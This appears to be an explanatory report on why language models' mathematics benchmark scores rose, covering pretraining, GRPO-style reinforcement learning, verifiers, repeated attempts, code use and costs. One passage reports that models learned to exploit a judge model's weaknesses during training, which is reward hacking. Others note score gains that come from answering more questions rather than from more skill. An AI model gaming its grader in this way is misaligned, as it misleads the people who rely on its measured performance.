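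Other groups generated data instead of finding it. Generated exercises seem to work best on models already trained on a lot of mathematics. MetaMath, an open model, was trained on rewritten GSM8K and MATH problems. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, its 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.3% on GSM8K but only 26.6% on MATH. Their own 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 36.2% on MATH before training on such exercises, and 46.8% after training on 776,000 problems with solutions.

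By 2025, some sets of solutions used for training were tiny. *LIMO* (2025) reports 94.8% on MATH and 57.1% on AIME, the harder competition, after training on 817 problems with long solutions. Its MATH score matches the one OpenAI's o1 achieved a few months earlier. According to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey, the LIMO team chose hard and varied problems, with solutions that were clearly organised and included checks of the work. *s1* (2025) describes using a similar method to cut 59,000 collected examples to 1,000.

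Such a small set of examples can't contain much of the mathematics the models used. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on nine times as many problems with solutions, and none scored above 7%. The main difference is what the models knew beforehand, and *LIMO* lists knowledge from earlier training as a condition for its method. The examples showed the model how to use that knowledge in a long solution.

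The solutions can also pass on skill from a stronger system, since those used to train *s1* came from a Google reasoning model. The other well-known *s1* result, that scores rise as the model writes for longer, is weaker evidence that the examples helped. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same rise in models that had never seen such solutions. Most of the rise came from low scores when the models were forced to stop early.

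### Why earlier reading decides what later training can do

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to start from, because a model that never reaches a correct answer earns no reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out the prominent view that this training mostly makes rare successes reliable. On that view, the text a model was trained on earlier limits what it can gain from reinforcement learning.

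In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on two open 3-billion-parameter models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both got the same reinforcement learning on competition problems. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, while Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it hit the length limit.

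Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of additional mathematical text before the reinforcement learning. The choice and amount of text both affected the final results in ways that the scores before reinforcement learning did not predict. Two collections of web mathematics improved Llama by similar amounts at first, but after reinforcement learning one led to large gains and the other to small ones, with the model still repeating itself. Llama also scored about the same after 70 billion tokens as after 100 billion, yet the version with 100 billion scored higher after reinforcement learning.

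The final experiment trained Llama on 220 billion tokens, ending with a mixture that included worked solutions. Its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH rose from 7.4% to between 26% and 31%, depending on the mixture. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions matched Qwen.

That comparison makes both models look somewhat better than they are. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a mathematical version of Qwen the first 60% of each problem in the same MATH sample, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama's rate was 3.8%. On a test from after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. Wang and colleagues found that worked problems helped most when they resembled the tests, and some of the problem sets they used were derived from GSM8K and MATH. Their results are good evidence that the text a model trains on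 before reinforcement learning changes what reinforcement learning can do, but weaker evidence of how much general ability that text adds.

Experiments from 2026 support the main finding in a setting where benchmark leaks are less of a worry. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with automatic rewards, and also trained a mathematics model. In mathematics, versions with longer initial training improved faster under reinforcement learning and finished with higher scores. *Select and Improve* (2026) examined what changes during the process and found that the largest gains came from the model learning which of its existing methods suits each problem, with no new methods appearing.

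Reinforcement learning seems able to do more than bring out what a model already knows. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly, but after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even under scoring that ignored layout. Wu and colleagues likewise found that correct rewards took Qwen past its previous ceiling on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. The experiments by Wang and by Shen and their colleagues used models of at most 3 billion parameters and runs that were short by industry standards, so they leave open how far much longer training can take a much larger model beyond what it learned from reading.

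## Why did training on checkable answers raise scores so fast?

Reinforcement learning can use any mathematics problem with a known answer, even if nobody has written out a solution. The model writes several solutions, a program rewards those whose final answer matches the key, the algorithm adjusts the model based on the rewards, and the loop repeats with other problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because people only have to supply problems and answers, a company can run the loop millions of times.

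OpenAI published the scores of its first reasoning model, o1, but not its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the fullest public description of the training loop, for a model named R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers gave a base model a short prompt that asked for the reasoning first and then the answer. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A solution earned one reward for the right answer and another for following the requested layout. In mathematics the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a checking program could find it. For coding questions, the checking program ran the model's code on a set of tests. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions to about 208,000 questions.

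The program did not evaluate the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a trained model as a judge for these questions because they had seen models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during long training runs.

### One round of training

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. It gives each one an advantage:

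advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. Leaving aside the reward for layout, each right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the parameters to make the tokens in the two right solutions more likely and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely.

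A rarer result among the eight attempts gets a larger push. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

GRPO keeps a single round from changing the model too much in two ways. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and a limit called the clip stops the credit from growing once that ratio has moved far enough. With a clip of 0.2, if a token in a correct solution started at a probability of 20%, it gets no more credit for rising above 24%. GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

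This assigns credit crudely, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage. A false start that the model later corrected gains as much as the step that solved the problem. Over millions of attempts, though, steps that usually lead to right answers gain more than steps that usually don't.

### Why progress can start abruptly

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The table gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts, so that the model can learn from it.

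| Pass rate on the problem | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

Early progress is slow because successes are rare, and each success makes the next one more likely. As a simplified example, suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem per round, and each group of eight that teaches it anything raises the log-odds of its pass rate by 0.5. A problem that starts at a 1% pass rate then takes about 32 rounds to reach 11%, and only six more to reach 60%. A problem that starts at 0.1% needs about 125 rounds to produce its first useful group. Someone who checked the score only occasionally would see no progress for a long time and then a large jump.

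In practice, models don't see a single problem many times. R1-Zero saw each question less than twice on average, so nearly all of its improvement must have carried over from one question to another. This carryover makes an abrupt start more likely, because practice on problems within reach can raise the pass rate on harder ones until the model starts solving those too. The pool of useful problems therefore grows as training goes on.

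The base model therefore matters a lot. DeepSeek's starting model already solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. If it had the same pass rate on every training problem, it would have learned something from 93% of its groups of 16 attempts. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% would have learned from only 2%. This fits Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that models with longer initial training improve faster under reinforcement learning.

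Practitioners treat the slow start as a routine problem to fix. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises training the model on worked examples first, and giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. These remedies aren't always enough. When Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in whole software projects, the run was stable but the model did not learn, so Verma had a stronger model teach it instead.

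### From o1 to R1-Zero and its successors

OpenAI's o1, trained this way, scored 74% on the 2024 AIME in September 2024, against 12% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's result the following January showed that the simple loop was enough. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same AIME papers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The first release of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes the lower figure as comparable to o1's.

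Contamination probably helped both models a little, since MathArena found strong signs of it in the 2024 AIME. It can't account for most of R1-Zero's rise, because the base model was trained on the same text and scored only 15.6%. At most, reinforcement learning could have made the model better at recalling memorized answers.

The model's solutions also changed in ways that nobody had specified. They grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and included more checking and more alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, then stops and goes back to the start to check its steps.

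One sharp rise in R1-Zero's training curve came from changing a single setting. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the length of the solutions jumped. Solutions that would have hit the old limit before reaching an answer could now earn a reward.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected outputs. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, which lowered its performance slightly. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so it kept most of R1-Zero's ability.

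By 2026 researchers had repaired several weaknesses of GRPO, and Verma describes four of the changes. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt got the same reward, and loosens the clip for tokens that are becoming more likely to keep the model trying unusual approaches. It outscored the R1-Zero recipe on AIME in half as many steps. Dr. GRPO removes a bias toward needlessly long solutions. GSPO computes the probability ratio for a whole solution rather than for each token, which prevents breakdowns when training mixture-of-experts models (models that use only some of their parameters for each token). In on-policy distillation, a stronger model scores the tokens that a weaker one writes. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that this method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed.

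### How much computing the training replaced

Pretraining is the stage that produces a base model, and more of it raises benchmark scores along a fairly regular curve. Almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI used this pattern to estimate how much more pretraining would match the effect of reasoning training. It plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computing used to train them and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then read off how much computing a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, and divided that by the amount used for GPT-4o.

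The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. Comparisons of other pairs of models on that set, the hardest MATH problems and mock AIME papers gave multiples from one to 100, with a central estimate of about ten. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the computing used. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a tenfold gain equals roughly fifteen months of average progress.

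Part of the gain comes from models writing longer solutions when they answer. To separate this effect from that of training, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended thinking mode, with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean about threefold from each.

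That split is only approximate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, so the size of the total depends on how long the model may think. Epoch AI also had few data points, some possibly contaminated, and had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. It ignored other improvements in training methods, which could make its estimate too low. The result is good evidence of a large gain on these benchmarks, but the estimate of ten is only the middle of a very wide range.

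Figures that the companies released in late 2026 make the guesses about base models more credible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better, and reinforcement learning does not affect it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, compares the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

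| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data in different units, so losses are comparable only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but scored below o1. The gains of 2024 therefore came almost entirely from changes made after pretraining.

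Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. These include better pretraining methods as well as the GRPO loop. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below most outside estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from an Anthropic co-founder that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generated training data and reinforcement learning.

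Pretraining contributed more to the mathematics results of 2026 than to the 2024 jump. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already created. He reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

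Pachocki and Kaplan were debating whether companies should agree on a limit to pretraining loss, and each stresses the evidence that suits his position. An outside estimate falls between their positions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that if base model quality stayed the same, the capability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would rise 52% as fast as the best of them have improved overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have happened without better base models.

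### What the models learned

These figures show that the training raised scores a lot, but not whether it gave the models new abilities or made existing ones reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing many attempts per problem. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. With a large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

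Reinforcement learning can raise a model's ordinary score while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time, for an ordinary score of 10.5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its ordinary score rises to 45%. If a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an expected score of 96%. The trained model's score is 50%.

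Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, in one case by nearly 30%. But the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On a set of university science problems, with 128 attempts at each, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version. Tests on programming and questions about images gave similar results. They concluded that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

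If that is right, it helps explain why scores rose so fast. A base model that solves many problems once in ten or fifty attempts already has most of what it needs, and training only has to make those successes frequent. Scores can then rise steeply without the model learning any new mathematics. These gains would run out once the model solved those problems reliably.

An experiment known as "Spurious Rewards" raised a bigger doubt. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised for mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote these gains on a 500-problem sample of MATH:

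| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 28.8 |
| agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 |
| an incorrect answer | 24.6 |
| nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| the requested layout | 16.4 |

Random rewards thus produced three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives different figures, which put the share at about two-thirds. Nathan Lambert, who helped with the experiment, explains there that before the training, this Qwen model already worked through the problem by writing computer code, without running it, in about 65% of its solutions. These solutions were more often right than the others. Training with random rewards raised the proportion of solutions that used code to above 90%.

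Random rewards could raise scores because the clip does not restrain all tokens equally, so it tends to make already common behaviour more common. Runs without the clip supported this explanation. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not show the effect, because they had no common habit that would help if strengthened. When the researchers gave no rewards, nothing changed, as the GRPO formula predicts.

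The episode is better evidence about Qwen, the model most academic studies used, than about reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen had also memorised much of the same MATH sample. Random rewards could bring out good habits, but they could not have taught the model which answers were right.

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards", and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. Their tests used unsuitable prompts or settings, cut answers off too early, or failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected layout. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Much of the reported gain therefore came from the model learning the test's format, which a few examples in the prompt would have taught it without any training.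 This weakens claims of large gains from odd rewards in small models, but not the results for o1 or R1-Zero, whose gains were far too large to come from learning a format.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenged the finding about many attempts. They pointed out that a model may reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and that this becomes likely with hundreds of tries. An AIME question has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

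Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used another language model to check each solution several times, and inspected doubtful cases themselves. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training. On programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare, two other models also stayed ahead of the versions they were trained from.

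Their result has limits. The trained model showed little or no advantage on MATH, on an easier contest, or on the university science problems, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A small model checked the solutions and may have misjudged some. Yue and colleagues had also considered that models might guess correct answers, and they read the solutions to the hardest 2024 AIME problems that their models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. But six problems are too few to outweigh a systematic check of two full contests.

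*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of both sides, reports that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when the models before and after training get the same number of attempts and the same prompts. Tu and colleagues also found that trained models attempt questions they would previously have declined. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek's ordinary model left 480 unanswered, while R1 left only 81. Mathematics benchmarks usually don't penalize wrong answers, so answering more questions can raise the score without any gain in skill.

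The same review also cites evidence that training can extend a model's abilities. In longer runs that kept the model close to a regularly updated reference copy, models produced solutions that did not appear in samples from the base model, and they improved most where the base model had been weakest. Another group found that GRPO favours solutions to which the model already assigns high probability. When they added a reward for correct solutions with low probability and trained for longer, the model proved more theorems when given many attempts.

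Later evidence favours Wen and colleagues on what the method can do, but Yue and colleagues remain largely right about the short academic runs they studied. Small-scale work still often reaches the same result as theirs. Verma, who trained models on one or a few graphics chips, titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The leading companies train on a much larger scale. Lambert guesses that 1% to 3% of o1's total computing went to the stage after pretraining, and 10% to 30% of o3's. He expects training at that scale to produce new behaviour, as reinforcement learning did for programs that play Go and chess.

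## What do repeated attempts, verifiers and tools add at answer time?

A developer can also raise a model's score without further training by using more computing on each question. The model can attempt the problem many times, think for longer before it answers, or write and run programs.

Repeated attempts are useful because a language model can write a different solution each time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, its attempts will differ somewhat. The difficulty is then to choose one answer from many.

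### Voting

The simplest way to use repeated attempts is to take the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 solutions to each problem. This raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Stronger models gained more percentage points, while a model with 20 billion parameters rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

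Their explanation is that correct solutions all end at the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end at different answers. They also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probability, but this made almost no difference because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it does not work for proofs.

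If a model has a 30% pass rate on a problem, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one is right about 97% of the time. A perfect verifier, which always recognises a correct solution, would therefore raise the pass rate from 30% to 97%. The result of a vote, which picks the most common answer, depends on how the wrong answers are spread. The table shows the two extremes, with ties broken at random.

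| Attempts | At least one is right | Vote is right if wrong answers all differ | Vote is right if wrong answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 54% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 10% |
| 40 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.4% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can work even when the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers vary. But if a problem tends to lead the model to one particular mistake, more votes make the result worse. The altered round-table problem, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered the original question instead, is prone to this kind of repeated error.

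### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier can pick a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues briefly trained a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems. This model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The researchers then trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, on the labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

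Adding a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. With a verifier, the version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters slightly beat the version with 175 billion that answered once. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the larger model took 26 times as much computing to train as the smaller one, whereas training the verifier added about 0.05%. But to answer a question, the small model had to write 100 solutions and the verifier had to read them all, which took roughly seven times as much computing as one answer from the large model.

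Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model without a verifier would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K if the trend with model size continued. The following year, Wang and colleagues reached 78% by taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by a later version of GPT-3.

The verifier worked well even when it was much smaller than the model writing the solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on coarse cues to judge them. Scores rose until the system had about 400 attempts to choose from, then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

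Verifier errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones. If 30% of 400 attempts are right, it accepts about 120 right solutions and three wrong ones, so a solution picked at random from those it accepts is almost always right. If only 1% of the attempts are right, it accepts about four right and four wrong, and a random pick is right about half the time.

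An exact check avoids this problem, which is why repeated attempts help most in programming, where a computer can run the tests, and in proofs written for a formal proof checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems a model solves at least once kept growing with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software faults, one model's share rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system solved 43%.

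On many tests, the share of problems solved grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by ten. This happens because a benchmark mixes problems with very different pass rates, and each tenfold increase lets the model solve another group of problems, which it gets right about a tenth as often. On a single problem, the gains level off, since a model that solves it in 10% of attempts is nearly certain to solve it within 50.

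### Checking each step

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each line of a solution as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Where possible, they chose solutions that had a wrong answer but that their current verifier rated highly, because labels on these were the most useful for training it.

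The resulting verifier gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps rated at 97% each give a score of 0.74. Nine steps rated at 99% and one at 20% give 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise good solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. A verifier trained to check each step picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. A verifier trained only on final answers did slightly better than voting, which takes the most common answer. The step-by-step verifier clearly beat both, by a margin that widened with more attempts. The ranking was the same on recent American school exams, which the model could not have seen in training. With 100 attempts per problem, the step-by-step verifier scored 72.9%, the answer-only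 verifier 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, and those trained with step labels still performed better.

Later verifiers of this kind still fell well short of perfect choice. *PRMBench* (2025) compared seven of them on pools of eight attempts per problem:

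| Method of choosing | MATH | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.8% | 40.3% |
| Step-by-step verifiers (range of seven) | 87.0–90.0% | 58.3–60.1% |
| Perfect choice | 96.2% | 79.8% |

The verifiers closed about two-thirds of the gap between voting and perfect choice on MATH, but only about half on the olympiad problems.

### Longer thinking

A reasoning model can also use more computing within a single attempt, by trying another approach or going back over its work. Researchers can shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or lengthen it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait" when the model writes it.

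*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. These are the scores up to 8,000:

| Token limit | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Doubling the DeepSeek model's token limit raised its score by 8.7 points the first time and 7.3 the second. The gains per doubling were similar, but each extra token helped less than the one before. In OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy on AIME also climbs smoothly with thinking time on a logarithmic scale. The computation needed for such steady gains grows quickly, because each one takes as much additional thinking as all the thinking before it.

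OpenAI then combined long thinking with repeated attempts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt, 83% by voting over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 therefore appears in a single attempt, and o1's last 19 points took about a thousand times as much computing.

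Choosing well among many attempts raised an AI system's score in a programming contest. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 points when it used tests and a scoring function to choose its 50, and 156 when it picked them at random. Under relaxed rules that allowed 10,000 submissions, it scored 362 points, above the gold threshold, without selecting among its programs, because the contest's own tests identified the best ones.

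Revising a solution can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the change in score from revising as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it ruins. Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and ruins 10% of its right ones. Revising then raises the score by five points if half its first answers are right, but lowers it by four if 80% are. In this example, revision lowers the score once the model gets more than two-thirds of its first answers right, so double-checking that helps a weak model can harm a stronger one.

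### Running code

Language models make arithmetic mistakes that a pocket calculator would not. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a whole program, which a Python interpreter then ran. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes code that stores the three numbers as named variables, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. The interpreter returns 8.

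With OpenAI's Codex model, this raised the GSM8K score from 65.6% with ordinary written steps to 72.0%, and to 80.4% with a vote over 40 programs. The gain was modest because about half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which the model could handle unaided. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, written steps scored 23.1% and programs 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same as for the small numbers, so most of these failures were in the arithmetic.

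Code also lets a model replace reasoning with search. One 2025 AIME problem requires the sum of the bases in which "17" divides "97". A solver working by hand has to notice that the base plus 7 must divide 56. A program can test every base from 10 to 1,000 and add up the ones that work. This doesn't prove that no larger base works, but the grader checks only the answer, 70.

Problems of this type ask for something finite that a computer can list or calculate. A program can count arrangements, find the smallest number with some property, or work out enough cases of a sequence for the model to guess the formula. It can also compute a constant to many digits, and the model may then recognise an exact expression for it. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch AI objected to xAI, which develops Grok, publishing AIME results obtained with Python, because contestants are meant to work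 by hand. A score obtained with code measures a different skill from the one the contest was designed to test.

FrontierMath lets models run code because researchers use computers too. Epoch AI supplies libraries for algebra, number theory, graphs and high-precision arithmetic, but stops each Python call after 30 seconds on ordinary hardware and keeps nothing in memory between calls. Plain Python can try perhaps a few hundred million simple cases in that time. A search over every subset of 40 objects has about a trillion cases, so the model must first find a mathematical way to narrow it.

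Code is much less help when a statement covers infinitely many cases. A program can disprove the statement by finding a counterexample, but checking a billion cases without finding one proves nothing about the rest. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a looser setup for its set of unsolved problems, in which the model has a command line and web search as well as Python, can use up to a million output tokens per run, and gets four runs at each problem.

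### What a record costs in 2026

More compute raised scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in January 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest ordinary setting, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the compute-heavy version, scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI ran the Pro version by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the different set-up may explain part of the gap.

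Repeating a run also adds solved problems. Epoch AI found that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight across both. A developer that reports the best of several runs will therefore tend to get a slightly higher score than one that reports a single run. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, which includes the 97.6% on Tier 4, gives "the maximum at any effort" for each test.

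The number of output tokens needed for a given score has fallen quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that a model from April 2025 needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2, on its low setting, needed 5 million for the same score that December.

For people buying answers, a better model is often cheaper than more attempts by a weaker one. Yang and colleagues charged every call in dollars, including the calls that judged other answers. They gave 60 competition problems to five cheap models and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered once. The best of the cheap models was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

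| System | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| The same model, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |

Extra attempts closed half the gap between the cheap model's score and Opus's, but made the cheap model more expensive than Opus. In programming, however, DeepSeek's model solved 99% of the tasks with a single answer to each, at half the price of Opus, which solved 93%.

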